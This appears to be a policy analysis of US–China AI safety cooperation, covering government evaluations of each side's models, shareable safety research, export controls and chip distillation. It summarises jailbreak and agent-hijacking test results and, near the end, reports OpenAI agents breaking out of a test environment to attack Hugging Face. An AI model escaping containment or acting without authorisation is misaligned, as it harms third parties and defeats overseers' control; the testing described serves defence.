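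The Americans helped lead the first exercise but are not listed as participants in the second or third. No Chinese institute is listed in any of the three, though the third included tasks in Mandarin. A Chinese institute could reproduce most of the fraud and leakage tests without joining the network, because nearly all the tasks come from public datasets. That would be an easy way to check whether Chinese and foreign testers get the same scores, but it would do little directly to reduce catastrophic risk.

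### Testing the other side's public models

Western governments have tested Chinese models several times without an agreement with the developers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly.

CAISI's results were specific enough for Z.ai to act on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that gave it up to 300 turns to build a working exploit. Its safeguards apparently react to malicious wording more than to dangerous work. The model did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of someone else's agent. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

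Outside tests also correct what developers publish about their own models. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months, using benchmarks it chose before seeing the results, including two that weren't public. This was longer than the British institute's estimate, which was based on hacking tests alone.

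Foreign testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest to being useful before a release. UK AISI and CAISI had eleven days between the model's launch and the planned release of its weights. TechInformed reported that they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and AISI put off its fuller comparison until the weights were out. The testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still released the weights, and there is no public sign that it changed the model first.

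Nobody has documented a Chinese developer changing a model because of a foreign government's test. The closest candidate is Moonshot's cut in hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced three months after the British and American test results, but the timing is the only evidence of a link.

DeepSeek looks more like a developer that did not respond. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model past its refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested. The refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro were still weak when AISI tested them the next year.

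American developers have acted on this kind of test. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them. But OpenAI already worked with CAISI, learned of the flaws privately and could update a product that runs on its own servers. Moonshot had no such relationship with CAISI, and Kimi K3's weights are now public.

A foreign institute would therefore have most influence after a Chinese developer finishes a model and before it publishes the weights. Z.ai had such a period when it tested GLM-5.3 with security partners for two weeks. If the British institute joined the next group of partners and reported its findings privately, Z.ai could act on them before release. This would cost little, but it would need Z.ai's consent, and probably Beijing's.

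#### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutes test American models too. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, against 94 kinds of risk and five jailbreak methods. Most of its authors work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It ranked Anthropic's Claude models safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families level or close behind.

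That ranking is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was much easier to jailbreak than American models. Both could be right, since the two institutes tested different versions of DeepSeek with different questions, but outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the testers. Each government also has a reason to suspect the other of favoring its own companies, though the Beijing team ranked an American model family first. The institutes could settle most of this in a few weeks by agreeing on one test and both running it on the same downloadable model.

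Western testers can download the best Chinese models and examine them privately. Chinese testers can reach Claude or GPT only through the companies' servers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in mainland China. A formal arrangement for shared testing would therefore give Chinese institutes more new access than Western ones, and Washington or London could use that as leverage in negotiations.

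### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer the most careful method for deciding what to share. The 22 authors include Conor McGurk of Safe AI Forum and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. For each area of research, they ask whether working on it with a rival would:

- make the most advanced AI systems anywhere more dangerous
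- help the rival catch up or get ahead
- reveal sensitive information, for example about weapons or national infrastructure
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They apply these questions to four areas. They find that protocols (written rules and best practices) and methods for verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used, are easier to share. Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share, though the authors don't think rivals should avoid sharing them.

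Evaluation standards are a good example of a safe topic. A standard might require developers to test for hacking ability before publishing weights, and to report how many attempts the model had and how much effort the testers put into getting a high score. Writing one mostly means setting down what both sides already know, so it is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. The writers don't need access to anyone's systems, and they can leave out weapons details.

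Even standards carry some risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries use international standards to help their own companies. They say Chinese firms have pushed standards through the UN's telecoms agency that foreign firms in China then had to follow, though they consider this an exception. A standard that is too detailed could also help someone build a dangerous model, for example by listing the exact laboratory skills that would make a model a biological threat.

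Elicitation is the risky example. It means getting the best possible performance out of a model, through better prompts, tools or training, so that a test shows what a skilled attacker could do with it. Some methods are as simple as telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found made it much better at many tasks. Developers of some reasoning models now build that instruction in.

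Sharing elicitation techniques raises concerns on every question. A technique that makes a model better at hacking in a test also makes it better at hacking outside the test, so sharing it could advance the most capable models and also help a rival's models. Techniques for biology or hacking may contain sensitive knowledge. If the two sides run the test together, each may need privileged access to the other's systems.

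However, testers need good elicitation methods to get accurate results. In the 2024 reading test, better instructions raised scores by about nine points. If Chinese and American institutes share a dangerous-capability test but not their best elicitation methods, the side with weaker methods will underestimate what its models can do. The institutes could share methods for harmless tasks and, for dangerous ones, report only how much effort they put into elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early prototypes of test environments that keep the questions private.

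The right answer about what to share can change over time. For example, a few discoveries in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have led to more efficient model designs that were no safer, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). These designs came from a field that looks like pure safety research, and they are most useful to developers short of computing power, like Chinese developers under American chip controls.

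Bucknall and colleagues focus on comparing the risks of cooperation and say little about its benefits, but the two are connected. Writing down what everyone already knows leaks little but also teaches little. For example, Chinese testers already use Western-style thresholds and British testing software, so another general document on best practice would add less in China than it would have in 2023. The most valuable exchanges probably involve knowledge that one side lacks, such as how to detect that an agent is trying to leave its sandbox.

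Experts disagree about which topics are politically feasible. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Taking feasibility and value together, the whole group favoured talks on nuclear risk, controls on biological knowledge in models, risks from non-state actors, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

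This is a small poll, mostly of people Kimmel knew, but it points to a real difficulty: the group, like the Asia Society, favoured biology, the subject in which detailed test questions are most dangerous to share. The two sides could exchange reports of attempted misuse and rules on who may use biological models, without sharing the test questions.

### When better safety tools lead to more risk

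RAND compares safety tools to "seatbelts and brakes" and warns that sharing them could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Suppose a developer releases a new agent only when its error rate is low enough, and a foreign institute gives it a tool that halves the errors. The developer could keep the same schedule and have half as many accidents, or it could release sooner and give its agents more freedom, losing some of the safety benefit.

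A small formula shows when the tool helps:

new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − a) × (1 + b)

Here *a* is the share by which the tool cuts the danger if the developer changes nothing else, and *b* is how much harder the developer then pushes. Suppose the tool cuts the danger by 20%. If the developer pushes 10% harder, risk falls to 0.8 × 1.1 = 88% of its old level. If it pushes 25% harder, risk stays the same, and if it pushes 40% harder, risk rises to 112% of its old level.

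*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed level of ability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, and the team with the most ability left wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Safety measures that take away less ability help in this model, because a team can adopt more of them and still win.

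Making safety easier to achieve can increase risk when developers also choose how fast to go. Robert Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and co-authors have studied models of this kind. The effect depends on how quickly the gains from extra speed shrink. If a developer that doubles its speed gains very little from going even faster, it will take most of the benefit of a new tool as safety. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, extra speed remains valuable, and the developer may speed up so much that it ends up less safe than before. In a simple version where the developer's loss from a disaster is fixed, the tool leaves risk unchanged if doubling the speed halves the value of a further increase.

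Nobody has measured *b* for an AI developer, so these models show only that backfire is possible. But there are reasons to expect a small *b* for much of what Western researchers might share with China. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and a better method for detecting deception doesn't give them more. Customers also don't buy a model because its weights are hard to steal or because it knows less about pathogens, so tools for those purposes give the developer little reason to speed up. A large *b* is more likely for tools that stop coding agents from faking their results, because these tools make the product better and companies already pay for them.

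Leading developers may also react by taking more risk if they see a Chinese rival catching up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer and a Chinese developer each add 10 percentage points of catastrophic risk, and a shared tool cuts the Chinese developer's contribution to 8.8 points. Total risk still falls as long as the leader's contribution stays below 11.2 points. A tool that mainly improves safety shouldn't provoke much of a reaction, but one that makes Chinese models noticeably better might.

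In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risk on average when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows it has a big lead can be more careful. CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI already publish how far Chinese models trail, so either side would learn little from shared tests of released models but much from scores for unreleased ones. If the two governments want to share anything about unreleased models, they should start with whether the safeguards worked and leave out how capable the model is.

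### Two nuclear precedents

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some of the sharing was public, including a December 1962 speech in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks.

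Explaining the locks to the Soviets also made sense under the race models. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, though a government that trusts its locks might spread its weapons more widely. That effect was probably small, because the superpowers were building their arsenals for other reasons. It's hard to say how much the American explanation influenced the locks that Soviet engineers built. But the Americans gave up very little, so even a small chance of preventing an unauthorised launch made the explanation worthwhile.

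The closest equivalents in AI are simple protective measures that a developer can build for itself once it has the idea. Examples are requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, or automatically cutting off an agent's network access when it requests permissions it shouldn't have. A Western institute can explain these measures without sharing code. Explaining exactly how its own systems detect intruders would be riskier, because an attacker could use the details.

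The second precedent went worse. From about 1994, American nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, worked with their Chinese counterparts on guarding and tracking nuclear material and on monitoring a nuclear test ban. In 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. These topics would have done fairly well on the four questions above, because better guards and records don't improve a warhead.

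In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing designs for American warheads. Los Alamos fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, during the investigation, and the exchange stopped. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count in 2000. The suspected theft of the best-known design, for the W-88 warhead, dated from the 1980s, before the exchange began.

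A programme that leaks nothing can still end because people suspect leaks elsewhere. American politicians didn't separate careful work on nuclear security from the same laboratories' other contact with China. The two countries resumed cooperation on nuclear security in the 2000s and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016, but they had lost several years. The laboratories' experience also explains why some scientists, especially Chinese-American ones, may not want to take part in an AI exchange.

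Organisers of an AI exchange can lower this risk, though not remove it, by getting written approval from their government for each topic, recording every file they share, and keeping people who work on unreleased models out of the project. If someone later alleges a leak, the record would show which files were shared.

### What the law allows

Bucknall and colleagues explain that American academics who work with Chinese researchers are supposed to check their collaborators against sanctions lists and their subject against the Commerce Department's list of controlled technologies. Published research generally falls outside US export controls, which is why academic cooperation has continued on a large scale. China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017. Unpublished code and technical help, however, may be subject to those controls.

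The rules are stricter for companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. An American needs a licence to give a listed company unpublished test code, even if the code is harmless. The department added Z.ai, the Chinese developer that has gone furthest in delaying a release for safety reasons, to the list in January 2025. A British institute has more freedom, unless the code came from the United States. The simplest way around the problem is to publish the tools, as the British government did with Inspect, though nobody should publish tests that would help an attacker.

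Chinese law also limits what Chinese participants can share. Rules from 2021 bar people in China from giving foreign organisations information about an undisclosed software flaw, unless the organisation makes the product. A joint hacking test could easily turn up new flaws that the Chinese team couldn't legally share with its foreign partners. In 2023 China also widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, without clearly defining what that includes. A Chinese researcher might reasonably hesitate to send test results abroad.

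The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would add further limits. The draft would restrict exports of some models' weights and source code, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It would cover models with at least two trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, if the developer trained them on what the government calls "important data". It would also cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by non-state actors and keep AI under human control.

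These controls are looser than they appear. They exempt research that is already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. They would not affect foreigners who use a Chinese model through its developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days after the proposal, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing seems more interested in having the power to stop a release than in stopping releases now, though the final rules may differ from the draft.

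If the draft takes effect, it will probably affect the three testing designs differently. Western institutes could lose the chance to download and examine a model if Beijing refused its developer a licence. They could still use the online version, but the developer would see their questions, and they couldn't test what happens when someone removes the safeguards. The world would be safer from that model in the meantime, so this loss is worth accepting.

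The draft would make joint tests harder. The Straits Times reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, so a foreign institute would need Beijing's permission to test an unreleased Chinese model on its own machines. A joint hacking test might also fall under the draft's limits on malicious-code and flaw-finding technology.

Both countries' laws leave the most room for parallel tests, because the written procedure can be public while each side keeps its models, questions and detailed outputs at home. The Chinese licences could make such a procedure more useful if Beijing required results from dangerous-capability tests before allowing a company to publish a large model's weights. An agreed procedure could then reach DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba together before release, when safeguards still matter. The reported terms of the draft include no such requirement,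 but officials might be easier to persuade while they are still writing the rules.

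## Compute controls as an alternative

Supporters of compute controls want to delay when Chinese developers build dangerous models. A government can pursue that aim and also engage with the developers to improve how they handle those models.

### How fewer chips could lower risk

The case for controls starts from the amount of computing that frontier models need. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics chips, and by 2030 a frontier model could need millions, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. A developer that can't get the chips has to train smaller models or wait. For this to lower catastrophic risk, four things have to happen:

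1. The rules cut the number of advanced chips that Chinese developers can use. This fails if the developers smuggle chips, rent them abroad or replace them with Chinese ones.
2. Having fewer chips slows the developers down. This fails if they find cheaper training methods, copy stronger models or pool their chips in one project.
3. The capability gap grows. This fails if the leading developers slow down just as much.
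4. Somebody uses the extra months to fix software, build defences or test the leading models more carefully. This fails if the leading developers only use the time to go faster.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip but not from Nvidia's newest generation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: China could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers, a third party in the US had to test them, and chips that passed through the US on the way faced a 25% tariff.

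Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Washington licensed almost 900,000 chips, including AMD's, between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report.

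Few of these chips arrived. Financial Express reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so in 2026 it did more than Washington to keep the H200 out. The companies clearly want Nvidia's chips. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that by late October an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $900,000, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

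The main tightening of export controls in 2026 came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and applied to rented chips. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If the data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the supplier must presume a violation.

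Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

The rule has gaps. It exempts computing that companies use only for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the operator of the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, so a loose reading of the exemption would let a lot of computing through. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

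Its legal basis is uncertain too. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court might conclude that the department needed that law.

Compute controls also have to be enforced. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over Nvidia chips that may have reached China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after leaks made the case public.

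### How much computing China has

Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million worldwide. It added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented capacity. A colleague who estimated demand from Chinese companies' workloads got almost the same number, but warned that this method involved more guessing and that both estimates could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' ownership at just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. This share is lower than ChinaTalk's partly because it excludes rented capacity.

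Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's total. The low end is fairly solid, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

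Renting matters most for frontier training because the rented chips are in much larger clusters. In November, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of all their computing, but a third of the computing they could use to train the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that over a third of all Chinese computing was rented. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* quotes a think tank's projection of a quarter by the end of 2026. The rented share of all Chinese computing is therefore uncertain by almost a factor of two.

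Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally export to China. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

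Chinese chips can't replace imported ones yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies memory and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as the hardest bottlenecks. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that China is about five years from having usable versions of the most advanced lithography machines.

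### How many months the controls add

ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November rule as compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing because of the rule. Each 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of all renting. ChinaTalk calls the rule's reach the biggest unknown in its model.

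A delay in computing isn't the same as a delay in ability. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that Remler also used, estimated that a 16-fold American lead in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead. It found that copying from American models recovers about half of that lead, leaving 6.5 months, as summarised by Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. A 16-fold lead is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

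capability gap in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio) × (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the share of the lead that Chinese developers recover by copying. With a ratio of 16 and a *d* of 0.5, the formula gives 6.5 months.

Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser one, Washington would let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, it would withdraw the H200 licences and enforce the limits on smuggling and renting. The table applies the formula to Rhodium's ratios, and the months are illustrative.

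| Chinese chip production by 2030 | Ratio under looser policy | Ratio under stricter policy | Extra months without copying | Extra months if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 | 17 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Grows quickly | 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Rhodium counts all computing, while the Institute for Progress counts only training, so the conversion assumes that both ratios rise and fall together. On these numbers, strict enforcement adds one to three months to the gap by 2030 if copying continues, and up to about six if copying stops. In 2027, enforcement would double the ratio from 6 to 12, adding 1.6 months with copying. This would be a useful addition to a gap of four to seven months, but a small one given the size of the political fight.

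Some analysts doubt that national totals matter this much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI capability depends on how much computing goes into a single project. OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced computing and DeepSeek barely 1%, so if Beijing made its companies pool their chips, a Chinese project could catch up or take the lead. AI Futures Project also notes that Chinese companies spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Part of the computing gap would therefore exist without controls, though Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy what they wanted.

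Graylin thinks the controls do burden Chinese developers, but that the developers have adapted so thoroughly that further tightening has less effect. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), also reports that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient.

### Distillation as a way round the controls

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and tasks and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. It filters out the bad answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones to the rest. The owner of the stronger model has already done the trial and error needed to find good answers, so the copier needs much less computing. According to Fudan University, a White House memo in spring 2026 accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil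 American models.

Chip rules don't stop distillation, because the copier only needs access to the stronger model. The formula suggests that making models harder to copy could widen the gap considerably. With a compute ratio of 16, cutting the share that copying recovers from a half to a quarter adds 3.25 months to the gap, as much as quadrupling the ratio would add if copying still recovered half. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could make copying somewhat harder themselves by checking who opens accounts, looking for bulk querying and hiding their models' reasoning. These measures inconvenience honest customers, and nobody knows how much they would reduce copying.

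Distillation could also make chip controls less effective than the formula assumes. If a follower can copy each new model within a few months of release, almost regardless of how much computing power it has, extra chips hardly affect when it acquires a dangerous skill.

ChinaTalk points out that a company still needs chips to run a copied model at scale. That limits what the company can sell, but it does little to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

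### What the extra months are for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On this view, compute controls also make the leading developers safer, because a longer lead gives them room to be careful. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have trailed in repeated evaluations for a year, but Americans still talk as if China were about to overtake them.

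If American companies never consider their lead large enough, they will use the extra months to speed up development. Compute controls would be more valuable if companies or governments committed in advance to use a lead of a given size for longer tests or later releases. Even without such a commitment, extra months before open models gain a dangerous capability help defenders, provided they install the fixes.

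### Whether scarce computing weakens safety work

People in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that chip restrictions leave less computing for safety tests, and that Washington would let more chips through if it really cared about safety. The claim about testing could be true, but they gave no figures and no example of a test that a developer had skipped. They would also benefit if it were accepted, since Chinese developers want more chips, and the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, could use the same argument.

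Testing for dangerous abilities is cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $16,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Publishing safety thresholds takes almost no computing. Naver and Cohere have published theirs, and they almost certainly have much less computing than Alibaba or ByteDance. A shortage of computing therefore can't explain why Chinese developers haven't published thresholds or full test results.

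Other safety work costs more. A developer that uses a second model to monitor everything its agents do has to keep paying for that computing. Training better safeguards competes with training better models. Graylin also found that developers spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips, and some of those engineers could otherwise work on safety. The claim is believable for this kind of work, though no figures support it.

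Chip scarcity might have a worse side effect, which is to encourage developers to release their models openly. A developer without enough chips to serve customers around the world has more reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has kept some of its models closed. This is consistent with the idea, but it is only one example, and laboratory leaders told Graylin that the choice was commercial. If scarcity does encourage open release, controls delay dangerous models but make it more likely that anyone can download them.

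A foundation could test the claim by offering a Chinese developer free computing for dangerous-capability tests, on condition that it publishes the results. A hundred H100s would be far below the November rule's limit of about 760 and would cost about $150,000 to $220,000 for a month, assuming $2 to $3 per chip per hour. Lawyers would need to check the Entity List, which would complicate an offer to Z.ai. Beijing's proposed export controls might stop a developer from running an unreleased model abroad, so the first tests should use a model whose weights are already public. The shortage was probably real if several developers accepted and published their results, and probably an excuse if all of them refused even with the legal problems solved.

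Researchers could also compare companies after the November rule, since those that rented the most computing will lose the most. But Chinese developers publish so few safety results that a fall would be hard to detect.

### Leverage or obstacle

According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of America's lead. If he is right, controls that protect the lead help keep Beijing willing to talk. They also give Washington something to offer in negotiations. Graylin suggests removing a few non-sensitive companies from the lists, conditionally and on a trial basis, because Washington could put them back if Beijing broke the deal.

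Evidence also supports the opposite view. Chinese officials turned the Geneva talks to export controls, and people in Shanghai told Graylin that chip rules and blacklists are now their main grievance with the United States. They also doubted that Washington would keep an agreement. On 17 November, the day after the new rule, Beijing threatened countermeasures.

The Shenzhen summit still took place two days after that threat. China did not mention the chip restrictions in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So tighter controls didn't stop official talks in 2026, though they may have made Beijing less willing to agree to anything demanding.

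There is little sign that the controls worked as leverage either. Nobody has pointed to a safety commitment that Beijing made in return for chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about easing them as it built up its own industry. Beijing has also kept most H200s out itself, so Washington can't gain much by offering more.

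A control gives the US leverage only if Washington would lift it in exchange for something. Most supporters want to keep the controls because they protect the US lead, and Beijing has no reason to make concessions over a restriction that will never end. Washington could keep the limits on chips and renting and offer to lift minor blacklistings instead. Bessent could put such a deal together because he leads the AI dialogue and his Treasury directed the writing of the November rule.

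Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a different argument for selling. He says sales keep China dependent on American technology and a ban would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Amodei thinks sales would help the Chinese industry. Beijing restricted H200 chips to promote Chinese ones even when Washington was willing to sell, which counts against Huang's argument.

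### What a funder or researcher can buy

Outsiders do much of the analysis behind the controls. Most published estimates of smuggling, renting and Chinese production come from a handful of organisations, several of which favour controls. A funder could pay for independent checks on the two most important numbers: how much renting the November rule stops, and how much of the American lead Chinese developers recover through distillation. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until about 18 January 2027, so work on the recommender exemption or on data centres inside the United States could still change the text. This work suits export lawyers, trade-data analysts and hardware engineers, and doesn't require Mandarin or contacts in Beijing.

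Enforcement also needs technical tools. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers just over 100,000 processors so far. Independent security researchers could test whether a dishonest operator can fool the software.

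One method of checking location relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signal can't travel faster than light, so:

distance to the chip ≤ reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least about 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A response within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away, unless someone has extracted its key. Timing checks would expose many smuggled chips, but only customer checks can reveal that a Chinese developer is renting a legally exported chip in Johor.

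Funding this work could interfere with engagement. Chinese scientists may not want to attend a dialogue funded by a foundation that also pays people to find smuggled chips, and their government may not let them. Using separate organisations for the two kinds of work would help, but Chinese officials could still find the shared funder in a public grants database.

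## Work on the leading Western developers as an alternative

Chip controls can lengthen the American lead, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide whether to use it to improve safety. Funders and governments can also try to influence those companies directly, by paying for research and outside tests or by passing and enforcing laws.

### Why start with the leaders

If the follower argument is right, help for the leading developers reaches each new danger months before Moonshot or Z.ai has to face it.

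Outsiders can also get access to leading Western developers much more easily than to Chinese ones. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Nobody has reported a Chinese developer giving a foreign group similar access. A Western foundation can fund METR without being subject to China's Overseas NGO Law. Western researchers can work at a leading Western developer, testify about it in the US Senate or talk informally with its staff.

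Supporters also expect good practice to spread. If Anthropic publishes a test method, Chinese developers can use it for free, so a grant spent in California might improve safety in Hangzhou as well.

### Failures and pauses in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Another case involved an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both counts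 can be right, since one incident can affect several organisations.

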